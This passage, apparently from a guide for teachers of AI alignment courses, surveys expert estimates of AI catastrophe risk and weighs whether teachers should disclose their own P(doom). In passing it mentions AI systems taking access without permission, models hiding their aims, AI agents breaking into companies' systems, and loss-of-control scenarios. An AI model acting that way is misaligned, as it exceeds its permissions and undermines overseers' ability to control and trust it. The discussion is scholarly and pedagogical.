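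Field found that answers like these fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can simply switch off a system that misbehaves, and they want AGI sooner. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to develop drives of its own, and favour caution. If Field is right, students who argue about the probability of extinction may really be disagreeing about whether AI is a tool or an agent, and it would make sense for them to discuss that first.

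### The sceptics' best arguments

Some familiar sceptical arguments are now weak. A respondent to Field's survey wrote that language models lack the reasoning "required to synthesise new knowledge", but AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman left mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal, partly because he saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Gowers says that arguments about extinction come in layers: the objections that first occur to people, the standard replies, the replies to those, and so on. His own main argument in early 2025, that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants, belonged to the first layer. Students who hear only first-layer scepticism will conclude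 that sceptics have not read the literature.

A better argument is that intelligence is not the same as power. Governments and companies control money, weapons, data centres and legal authority, and a clever system has only the access that people give it or fail to guard. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that societies adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous and can limit its use. Governments have already shown that they can intervene. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The usual reply is that people may gradually hand over control because the systems are useful, until taking it back becomes too disruptive. That is plausible, but it is a claim about economics and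 politics, on which machine-learning researchers have no special authority.

Sceptics can also object that the case for catastrophe is hard to test, because misbehaviour counts as evidence of danger and good behaviour can be explained as a model hiding its aims. An argument that fits every observation should not gain much support from any of them. People who accept the case can answer that it predicts how weaker systems will behave, for example that they will take access without permission, and that some of these predictions have come true. This answers the objection for the claim about goals, but not for the claim about overpowering institutions, which still lacks a good early test.

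Other sceptics accept that AI could do enormous damage but expect it to happen differently. One of Field's respondents thought the main misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as false news, inequality and autonomous weapons. This view is especially useful for students because it shows that someone can worry about AI without expecting rogue AI to cause the catastrophe.

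### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The 2023 survey is the best-known source for researchers' estimates. About half of the respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median was 5 per cent. A quarter estimated the probability that this happens within the next 100 years, and their median was also 5 per cent. The remaining quarter estimated the probability that human inability to control AI causes such an outcome, and their median was 10 per cent.

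That is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI might cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of the ways together. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern the year before, and its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests a convincing explanation: different people answered each version of the question, people like round numbers, and the true median is near the boundary between 5% and 10%.

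Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Of those asked, 55 per cent said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will one day exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, later regretted it because the survey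 asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption matters less than it might. One question did ask respondents to suppose that such machines will exist and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9 per cent. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment did not include that assumption, yet its mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent. Having to assign some of the probability to good outcomes probably lowered people's answers more than the assumption raised them.

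In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to another suspicion, that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15 per cent of those contacted took the survey, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished it, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Most persuasively, the researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median answer of 5 per cent. People like Dietterich are still missing from the results. AI Impacts thinks there are few of them, but relies on an informal poll that only twelve people answered.

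The reply is weaker against Dietterich's broader point that most respondents were not carefully analyzing risk. AI Impacts largely concedes this. It calls the forecasts unreliable and correctly makes the more modest claim that the survey refutes the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried.

### A different question, different people

University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 per cent of answers. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 per cent, behind hype. A further 4 per cent were about alignment and control.

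Karanam presents this as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It does show that few researchers think first of extinction. But it doesn't contradict the 5 per cent median, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may well worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had similar worries, and 86 per cent of them considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4 per cent, though that figure comes from AI Impacts, which ran a rival survey.

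People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of an existential risk summit asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the range was 5 to 95. The question did not mention AI, so the figure covers every cause. It also shows a selection effect, because few people who think the risk is negligible attend such a summit. The audience at a public event at Harvard was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 per cent before the event began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey.

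The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 has the newest figures from a standing panel of experts. It asks about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and avoids the vague term "disempowerment". Its forecasts are conditional on how fast AI progresses by 2030. The table compares its medians with earlier ones, including those from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

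| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| Experts on the standing panel | 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
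| Experts on the standing panel | 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Attendees of the existential risk summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

Each survey asked about something slightly different, so a teacher should not show students the table's last column without the others. The form of the answer can also matter. In one experiment from the tournament's organisers, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, since the effect has been seen only once and many of its respondents gave figures of 10 per cent or more, which are very unlikely to be failed attempts to express a tiny probability.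 This is a fair reason to think that researchers mean the figures they give, but it doesn't show that they know how likely extinction is.

### Which experts should students trust?

Deferring to experts works well for climate change because people with different training and interests have converged on the same answer. On AI catastrophe, estimates of the risk rise with people's involvement in the subject. Superforecasters give the lowest estimates, AI researchers give higher ones, and people who work on existential risk give the highest. Either the people who know most are rightly more worried, or worried people are more likely to take up the work.

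Field favours the first explanation, inferring that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Only 21 per cent of the experts surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and those who knew it were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. People can be skilled at building AI systems without knowing how they might go wrong. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the worry convincing have more reason to learn its vocabulary. Short readings on AI risk also did not measurably change the respondents' minds, which is some evidence against the idea that they only lacked information.

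Field's sample was small and not very neutral. About a tenth of the 1,090 people contacted replied. Safety researchers made up 9 per cent of respondents, or roughly ten people, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The survey found that 77 per cent of experts think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure may therefore be too high, though the academics in the sample also agreed on average.

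The AI Impacts survey has some evidence for the second explanation. Researchers who had thought a great deal about the subject gave estimates similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of researchers who had barely considered it. If thinking about the subject made people much more worried, the difference should have been far larger. This suggests that much of the gap between ordinary AI researchers and the summit's attendees comes from selection, although years of professional work may teach people things that casual thought does not.

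Superforecasters have a better claim to neutrality and a record of being right. But *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that their record covers short time horizons and that nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Students may ask a chatbot instead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the AI Impacts question. Because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

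Because informed people disagree and no group of them is obviously more credible than the rest, a teacher who defers to them can conclude that the question is open but can't settle on a probability.

### Why probabilities do not fit the scheme

The epistemic criterion suits questions with a few distinct answers. A probability can take any value, and people who give different values may not hold meaningfully contrary views. Someone who says 5 per cent and someone who says 20 per cent both think that humanity will probably survive AI, and both think the risk is far higher than anyone would accept on a flight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates by well-known figures, from less than 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun and Yampolskiy hold contrary views, but most of the people between them differ by degree.

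A teacher also cannot check a P(doom) against a record, as one could check a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on many days. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures have no data behind them and lend scientific authority to a guess. The article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shows how easily the figures change when people repeat them. Still, a person who refuses to give a number has to act as though the risk were large or small, and stating a guess at least lets others see the basis for the decision. A teacher can use the figures as reports of what people believe without presenting them as measurements.

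What makes small probabilities matter is the size of the loss. There are about 8 billion people alive, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent, in expected deaths, to

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

Even a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction, the top of the range given for LeCun, means 800,000 expected deaths. Gowers reasons the same way about reducing the risk: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. On this view, experts whose estimates differ by a factor of fifty can agree that the risk deserves serious effort, and the exact probability matters less than whether anybody knows how to reduce the risk.

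Other people reject the reasoning, and they have good grounds. If a large enough loss can make up for any lack of evidence, anyone can demand almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Multiplying the probability by the loss also treats a guess as a measured frequency. Gowers' example assumes that mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out whether they had. Some people also deny that a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone is morally the same as the certain loss of 80 million people, though they may think it better or worse. The objection about terrible outcomes is strong when the probability is one in a billion, but weaker when it is 1 per cent, a level of risk that people routinely insure against.

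Teachers should also avoid multiplying survey medians by the world's population. The main AI Impacts question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how much of the 5 per cent median refers to everyone dying.

Two people who agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. A teacher can separate the two questions by asking students for a probability, then for the highest probability they would accept, and then for their reasons for each.

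### Priorities and a pause

Critics quoted in Scientific American say that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Grace answers that these concerns together are a reason for care. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is compatible with both positions, since it calls for reducing the risk of extinction to be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks" and does not rank it above AI's present harms. A person who thinks catastrophe quite likely may still work on present harms because they are easier to reduce. Another may think catastrophe unlikely but put it first because nobody could recover from it. Evidence bears on the probabilities, but much of the rest of the dispute depends on values, so the dispute would stay open even if the forecasts converged.

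Whether to pause AI development is open by every criterion that gives a result, and it is politically contested. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view, while President Trump opposes a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Researchers may have become more favourable to slowing down. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved.

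Neither result settles whether to pause, because a person's P(doom) does not determine which policy they should support. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent may oppose a pause in one country because they expect less careful developers elsewhere to take the lead. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, and its signatories need not agree on when to use them.

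### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report can give teachers a model for describing this kind of disagreement. Governments set it up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its first full edition, in January 2025, drew on 96 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, and a second followed in February 2026. The first edition's discussion of loss of control begins with the experts' agreement that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause it. It then describes how they differed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

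This is better than writing that "experts disagree", because it tells readers which question the experts disagree about. It also keeps the third group distinct from the other two. A debate between believers and sceptics would leave out people who think catastrophe probably won't happen but want governments to prepare for it anyway, although the surveys suggest that many AI researchers hold roughly that view.

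The report has two weaknesses as a teaching text. It does not give the number of experts in each group, so a reader cannot tell an even split from a handful of dissenters. The point on which the experts agree concerns the systems of the time, so teachers need to check it against each new generation of models. A teacher who borrows the format could add the survey medians, note who answered and what they were asked, and date every statement about what present systems can do.

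## Should teachers tell students what they believe?

Most teachers who treat AI catastrophe as an open question have a view on it, and sooner or later a student will ask what it is. Disclosure means telling students one's view as one among others, while advocacy means trying to persuade them to adopt it. McAvoy (2017), in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, admits that the distinction can be unclear and that advocacy is sometimes justified. Many American teachers urge students to register to vote, for example, though registration is voluntary. A teacher can disclose a view and still teach nondirectively, but advocacy is directive by definition. A facilitator who brings up a personal fear of extinction every week has probably moved from disclosure to advocacy, whether or not they meant to.

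### The neutral chairman

A well-known case for teachers keeping their views to themselves comes from Lawrence Stenhouse, a British curriculum developer. In 1967 the Nuffield Foundation and the Schools Council commissioned him to design a humanities course for pupils aged 14 to 16. It covered subjects on which society accepts people's right to disagree, such as war, divorce and the roles of men and women. *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It* (Rudduck, 1988), a review by one of his close colleagues, describes the method. Pupils discuss a collection of evidence, which may include literature, journalism and history. The teacher acts as a "neutral chairperson", who asks courteous questions and holds pupils to a reasoned reading of the evidence but does not join in the discussion.

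Stenhouse wanted teachers to stay neutral mainly because of their authority. Pupils are used to teachers being right, so they may give a teacher's opinion more weight than the reasons for it deserve. Teachers also disagree with one another and with pupils' parents, which makes it hard to justify giving one teacher's opinion special standing. Stenhouse saw neutrality as a procedure for getting pupils to reach a judgement and take responsibility for it. He did not think that teachers lack opinions or that all opinions are equally good.

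The neutral-chairman method limits what the teacher says, but somebody still has to choose the evidence. Bagley reports that when specially trained teachers used the method with materials on race relations, pupils became moderately more tolerant, and the change was statistically significant. Most people would welcome that result, but it suggests that a class can move in one direction even when the teacher doesn't state a view. A facilitator who never mentions a P(doom) but assigns only the five core readings on catastrophe from MIT's student group still isn't neutral in choosing the evidence.

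### Kelly's four stances

Kelly (1986), in *Discussing Controversial Issues*, distinguished four roles that a teacher can take. The table applies them to alignment courses.

| Stance | Raises the question? | Gives rival views a fair hearing? | States own view? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive neutrality | No | Does not arise | No | A lecturer keeps to technical material and declines to discuss extinction |
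| Exclusive partiality | Yes | No | Yes, or takes it for granted | A lecturer teaches that catastrophe is likely, or absurd, and leaves out the other side |
| Neutral impartiality | Yes | Yes | No | A facilitator chairs the discussion and keeps a P(doom) private |
| Committed impartiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | A facilitator gives a P(doom) with reasons and invites students to criticise it |

Stenhouse's chairman practises neutral impartiality, leading discussion without sharing their own views. Kelly defends committed impartiality, arguing that teachers can say what they believe and still give every view a fair hearing. The Canadian education network EdCan describes neutrality as a personal stance and impartiality as a discipline of teaching. Teachers who keep their views to themselves can still steer a class through framing, emphasis and choice of materials. When teachers do share their views,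 students who disagree also get practice in arguing with somebody in authority.

In *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure*, Journell (2016) adds that teachers who try to hide their politics usually fail. During the 2008 US presidential election, Journell observed four teachers who refused to say whom they supported. All four gave signs of their preference, and one regularly showed speeches by Barack Obama but nothing from the Republican side. In 2012, Journell asked 26 students of another such teacher to guess his vote. The teacher had said privately that he was voting for Obama. Eleven students guessed correctly from things he had said in class. Eight more guessed Obama but had no clear reason or relied on the teacher's background, four guessed Mitt Romney, and three had no idea.

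Journell concludes that hidden opinions are more dangerous than open ones, because students who can't recognise a remark as opinion will take it as fact. Two other teachers in the 2008 study told their classes whom they supported. One was careful to give students' opinions equal weight, while the other called Republicans "evil", among other names. Surveys at the start and end showed no shift towards either teacher's politics, and one conservative student said the second teacher had made him more of a Republican.

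This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two classes, and Journell offers no matching comparison for classes whose teachers kept quiet about their views. So the claim that hidden views persuade more than open ones is a plausible guess. Some of the students who could not identify their teacher's vote may have had a teacher who was fair when they were paying attention.

### Objections to disclosure

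Teachers have been wary of Kelly's advice. Miller-Lane, Denton and May (2006) interviewed twelve secondary teachers in a rural American county for *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion*. Most preferred to act as impartial facilitators. One of their reasons was that nobody could guarantee a tolerant environment.

The philosopher Harry Brighouse gives a fuller defence of silence in *Should teachers of controversial issues disclose their opinions?* (2014). Brighouse has taught a university course on contemporary moral issues for more than two decades, usually to classes of 80 or 160 students, and the topics all have powerful arguments on more than one side. Brighouse worries that disclosing an opinion would suggest that the professor considers the question settled. Many students also arrive expecting a liberal professor to tell them what to think, and are quickly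 disappointed when Brighouse doesn't.

Brighouse's best argument for professors withholding their beliefs is that it helps them support students who hold minority views. These students are often more afraid of their classmates than of the professor, who can support their right to be heard and strengthen their arguments. Students may take this help as a performance if they know the professor disagrees with them, so it is more convincing when they don't know what the professor believes. But Brighouse discloses more in small, advanced classes, where students know the professor better, and does not claim to know how well either policy works.

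Kelly and Minnes Brandes (2001), in *Shifting Out of "Neutral"*, object to neutrality for a different reason. (This is Deirdre Kelly, not the Thomas Kelly of the four stances.) They studied twelve beginning teachers committed to social justice, and want teachers to draw attention to the perspectives of subordinated groups. In an alignment course, this might mean asking why people whom AI systems already harm have so little place in a debate about extinction. The request is reasonable, but choosing whose perspectives to emphasise also expresses the teacher's values, so a teacher who does this has a good reason to tell the class about the choice.

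Disclosure also does less to correct a teacher's bias than Journell's argument might suggest. Standley points out in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator* (2025) that teachers may misrepresent evidence against beliefs central to their identity. A teacher who changed career because of AI risk might sincerely try to explain the sceptics' case and still explain it badly. Disclosing the belief warns students of this but does not improve the explanation. Standley also wants teachers to model good habits of belief, which favours some disclosure, since students can learn from watching someone weigh evidence and admit doubts.

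Kelly is right that a teacher can be both outspoken and fair. But Brighouse's approach is fair too, so this doesn't show that teachers have a duty to share their views. Whether they should depends largely on how disclosure affects students.

### Hess and McAvoy's study

The largest body of evidence comes from the research behind *The Political Classroom*. From 2005 to 2009, Hess and McAvoy used surveys and interviews to study American high school classes in three states, with 1,001 students in total.

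The study probably had 35 teachers in 21 schools. McAvoy, who helped to run it, writes of 35 surveyed teachers, but an interview with Hess in the education magazine Kappan gives the number as 21, and Michigan Public's *Politics In The Classroom* (2015) has 21 teachers in 35 schools. Since 21 teachers could hardly have worked in 35 schools, somebody probably swapped the figures. McAvoy also reports one result for 518 students, about half of those in the study, who were presumably the ones who answered that question.

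Of the 518 students, 79 per cent had no objection to social studies teachers telling a class what they thought about the issues under discussion. When interviewed, students who approved of this still objected strongly to teachers who pushed their opinions. The teachers were more anxious about this, and about half of the 35 worried that sharing a view would influence students. Hess told Kappan that the researchers never saw evidence of students adopting their teachers' views, and that disclosure had no relationship with the quality of discussion.

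Students from poorer families were more likely to misinterpret the views teachers shared, and there was some evidence that they spoke less when teachers shared them. Hess connects this with differences in literacy. In an alignment course, newcomers who don't know the field's vocabulary might be at a similar disadvantage, though nobody has checked.

The study can't show what disclosure does by itself, because the teachers chose whether to disclose. Those who did may also have been better at handling disagreement, which would hide any harm disclosure caused.

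### Political seepage

Hess and McAvoy use the term "political seepage" for views that slip out in asides. McAvoy imagines an economics teacher who remarks that every indicator shows the economy improved under President Obama, and that anyone who denies it doesn't know what they are talking about. The teacher thinks this is a fact, but whether it is true depends on the indicators and the period chosen. Some students will accept the claim and others will think the teacher is partisan, all without having seen any data. Seepage also includes sarcasm and partisan jokes. McAvoy told Michigan Public that this was the most troubling practice in the study because it divides a class into insiders and outsiders.

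McAvoy cites research by Nancy and Richard Niemi in which teachers who let their political views slip in class typically did not remember doing so and believed that they kept their politics out of their teaching.

A lecturer in an alignment course can reveal an opinion in passing, by saying "if we're all still here in ten years", referring to "doomers", or showing a picture of the Terminator. This is worse than stating the opinion openly, because it gives students nothing to examine. Teachers who have decided to stay silent about P(doom) should be especially careful to avoid it. Recording a lecture would be a better way to check for such remarks than relying on the lecturer's memory.

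Seepage is also one reason to doubt students' reports that a teacher's views did not influence them. Hess and McAvoy found that classmates often disagreed about whether their teacher had disclosed a view at all, and students who miss a disclosure cannot report its effect. Students also said that disclosure affected their peers' beliefs but not their own, which cannot be true of everyone in a class. Students can't observe what they would have believed if the teacher had stayed silent, so even honest reports are guesses.

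The approval figure has a related weakness. Students tended to approve of whatever they believed their own teacher did, which the researchers attribute to students liking their teachers. Some of the 79 per cent may have been expressing affection for a teacher more than a considered view about disclosure.

### What have experiments tested?

A convincing experiment would randomly assign teachers to disclose or withhold their views throughout a course. It would then compare students' beliefs, their trust in the teacher, their willingness to disagree and their confidence in the marking. Nobody appears to have done this, for AI or any other subject. In most existing experiments, students react to a description of a professor they have never met.

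In *Professors' Politics and Their Appeal as Instructors*, Giersch (2019) showed students at a North Carolina university a fictitious politics course whose instructor was randomly presented as a liberal Democrat, a conservative Republican or someone with no stated politics. Students who shared the instructor's politics were no keener to take another class with that person than with the neutral instructor, but students on the opposite side were less keen. The conservative instructor put off Democrats most, cutting the odds that they would express greater interest by more than 75 per cent. The study tested whether students would sign up, which matters to a voluntary course that hopes to attract sceptics.

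How strongly a professor holds a view may matter more than whether students know about it. *Political Professors and the Perception of Bias in the College Classroom* (Liebertz and Giersch, 2021) reports survey experiments at two public universities. Students were indifferent between nonpolitical and moderately political professors, but those with opposing views found a class much less appealing when the professor's ideology seemed intense. If this carries over to AI, a teacher could calmly state a high P(doom) with little effect on the class's appeal, but an impassioned statement would put off sceptics, who are needed in the discussion.

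In an undergraduate thesis, *University Influence on Students' Political Ideologies*, Sharf (2021) told students at the University of California, Riverside, that a professor supported or opposed a policy. Democrats became more opposed to the policy when the professor opposed it, which was also their party's position. The other shifts were not statistically significant. One sentence about a stranger is very different from a semester with a teacher, but the result is a reason not to assume that professors have no influence.

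There is little evidence on trust. Giersch found that the instructor's politics did not affect students' views of the instructor's expertise, but a student may consider a professor knowledgeable and still expect unfair treatment. No experiment seems to have tested whether disclosure makes students less willing to dissent, so the best available guides are Brighouse's argument about minorities in a class and Hess's observation about poorer students.

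There also seems to be no experiment on whether disclosure changes how fair students think their grades are. Inside Higher Ed describes Darren Linvill and Will Grant's survey of 232 undergraduates in the United States and Australia. Students who felt entitled or cared most about grades were much more likely to see their instructors as biased, regardless of their own politics or their instructors'. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of bias. A teacher who discloses a view can reduce worry about unfair grading by publishing the marking criteria and showing the class a strong essay that reaches the opposite conclusion.

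The most reassuring evidence comes from real university courses. Woessner and Kelly-Woessner (2009), in *I Think My Professor is a Democrat*, found that students could identify their political science professors' party loyalties despite the professors' efforts to stay neutral. Students drifted towards the Democrats during the semester, but this was unrelated to the professor's actual or perceived party. Measuring changes in students' views is better evidence than asking them whether anyone influenced them. But many people grow up with a party loyalty, while a student may first think about AI catastrophe in the course itself. A new opinion is probably easier to change.

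People outside the classroom also judge a teacher's disclosure by whether they share the belief. *Americans’ Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools* (Torres, 2026) reports a national survey experiment about a teacher who told a class how he had voted in 2024. Among Democrats and Republicans, 55 per cent disapproved if he had voted for the other party's candidate, and 35 per cent disapproved if he had voted for their own party's. Course organisers who share a facilitator's fears may therefore be poor judges of how one-sided the facilitator sounds.

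### Adults who chose to come

Much of this literature concerns children, but most students in alignment courses are adults. The argument against using compulsory schooling to promote a view does not apply to adults, and McAvoy accepts that the limits may be different for university teachers. Members of a reading group can also stop coming, although a student who needs the credit from a university class is less free to leave. Laws that restrict what teachers may say may also treat children and adults differently.

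People who volunteer for a course on catastrophic risk are often worried already, so a worried facilitator may be agreeing with nearly everyone in the room. A lone sceptic then has to disagree with both the facilitator and the group. Brighouse's case for silence is strongest in this situation. In a field-building course, the facilitator may also help decide who gets an introduction, a fellowship or a job, which gives participants a reason to sound concerned even though nobody marks their work.

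On the other hand, an expert's belief can be evidence. An alignment researcher's P(doom) is an informed judgement about a matter of fact, unlike a civics teacher's vote, which is little evidence of who should be president. Withholding that judgement deprives adult students of evidence they could reasonably use. But students will probably give their teacher's estimate much more weight than one anonymous answer among the thousands in a survey. A teacher can correct for this by giving the survey medians at the same time.

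Withholding their views is often impractical for alignment teachers, many of whom have published essays or signed public statements that students can look up. A student who finds the teacher's name under a warning about extinction may regard "I'd rather not say" as evasive. Hess told Kappan that high school students tended to assume that teachers who didn't share their views weren't allowed to, which was untrue. That assumption may be partly true of a teacher who works at an AI company and has agreed to keep some things confidential. Such a teacher should tell the class which subjects the agreement affects.

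### Beliefs and interests

Teachers can reasonably wait before disclosing their beliefs, but they should disclose their interests in the first session. An interest is a job, shareholding, grant or other stake that gives a person a reason to favour a conclusion. The arguments for keeping beliefs private do not apply to interests, because knowing who pays the teacher does not give students an opinion to copy. It also helps them judge why the course has the readings and speakers it does. Students are unlikely to ask about a grant they have never heard of, so the teacher needs to raise it.

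Barak, the Harvard lecturer who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, goes further than a formal notice. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he acknowledges that he can get speakers from OpenAI more easily and knows the company's methods better. He tries to include a range of speakers, but is unsure how well this is working and expects to hear from the students. These admissions help students see how his job might have shaped the course. But students can only judge the lectures they hear, and they are badly placed to notice which speakers are missing. A critic from outside the companies could check the syllabus for such gaps.

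Brighouse's 2015 review of Hess and McAvoy's book is another good model. So that readers can decide how much to discount the praise, Brighouse discloses in a footnote that he had worked with both of them, read several drafts and written the afterword, and that Hess had just become dean of a school he is affiliated with.

Students can't always tell from a teacher's job or funding which way the teacher is likely to lean. Someone who works at an AI company has a reason to play down the danger, because alarm might bring regulation, but someone on its safety team also has a reason to present safety work as vital. A teacher with a grant from a safety funder has a reason to take catastrophe seriously, since a funder who stopped worrying would presumably stop paying. The funder may also have chosen the teacher for being worried already, in which case the money did not cause the belief. Teachers can't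 reliably diagnose their own bias, but they can tell students who pays them and whether the payer had any say in the syllabus.

### Three replies to "What's your P(doom)?"

Suppose a safety researcher who puts the risk at about 20 per cent is leading a discussion, and a participant asks for their estimate.

The researcher could reply, "That's for you to decide." McAvoy imagines a government teacher, Mr Ford, who gives this answer when students ask about a ban on assault rifles, then asks someone from each side to make the best argument for the view they disagree with. The follow-up is useful because it keeps students talking to one another. But the reply suits policy questions, which citizens can decide, better than factual ones such as how likely a catastrophe is. A more honest reply would be, "I'll tell you at the end, once you've written down your own estimates." The estimates should stay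 private. Hess no longer asks people to declare an opinion at the start of a discussion, because it is hard to change your mind after taking a public position.

The second possible reply is "About 20 per cent." This is the least useful reply, although it sounds the most candid. It does not specify which outcome the researcher means, by what date, or the reasons for the estimate. Participants can only accept or reject it, and people who have just heard a number tend to keep their own guesses close to it.

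The third reply takes longer. McAvoy suggests that Mr Ford could have said he leaned against the ban, mentioned that he was troubled by a poll showing most Americans supported it, and asked the students who agreed with him to respond. The researcher could do the same: "I'd guess there's a 10 to 30 per cent chance of extinction or permanent loss of control this century. My main reason is that we can't reliably check what goals a model has. But most AI researchers who answered the best-known survey gave lower figures, and I can't show you how an AI system would hold on to power. If you agree with me, how would you answer those points?"

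This is committed impartiality, and it is the best of the three. The researcher defines the estimate and gives a reason for it, so participants can examine both. The researcher also puts the hardest question to allies, so a sceptic does not have to challenge the whole room alone. This can still turn into advocacy if the researcher picks a weak objection, so the objection should be one that an informed sceptic would choose. A teacher who puts the risk below 1 per cent should answer the same way, perhaps by admitting that AI agents have already broken into real companies' systems and asking the other sceptics in the room why that doesn't worry them more.

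## What is indoctrination, and can courses bring it about?

Critics may call a course indoctrination if almost everyone in the class ends up agreeing with the teacher, even if the teacher disclosed their view carefully and answered objections fairly. The word once simply meant teaching, and it became an accusation around the First World War. Philosophers of education broadly agree that indoctrinated people hold beliefs in a way that is closed to evidence. They disagree about whether the fault lies in the teacher's aims, the methods, the subject matter or the state of the students' minds.

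### Aims, methods, doctrines and results

According to I. A. Snook, a person indoctrinates by teaching a claim, P, "with the intention that the pupil or pupils believe P regardless of the evidence". Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, argues that this intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for indoctrination. A devout teacher may sincerely think that all possible evidence supports the faith, and so have no wish to shield pupils from any of it. The pupils may still end up closed to contrary evidence, because the teacher decides what they see and how to frame it. Another teacher may intend to indoctrinate but be so inept that the students see through the plan, which makes it a failed attempt rather than indoctrination. A facilitator who honestly believes that sceptics about AI risk have nothing worth reading may, like the devout teacher, close students to contrary evidence without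 intending to.

Other accounts define indoctrination by its method. On the version that Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, finds promising, teachers indoctrinate when they get students to believe something without enabling them to assess it rationally, as in a compulsory class that penalises students for questioning the existence of God. But teachers also drill children in multiplication tables, and few people object. And skilled indoctrinators often supply arguments, so students can learn a doctrine along with its standard proofs and replies to heretics, and reason fluently within it. A student who can answer every objection to the catastrophe argument may therefore have thought hard about it or only memorised the answers.

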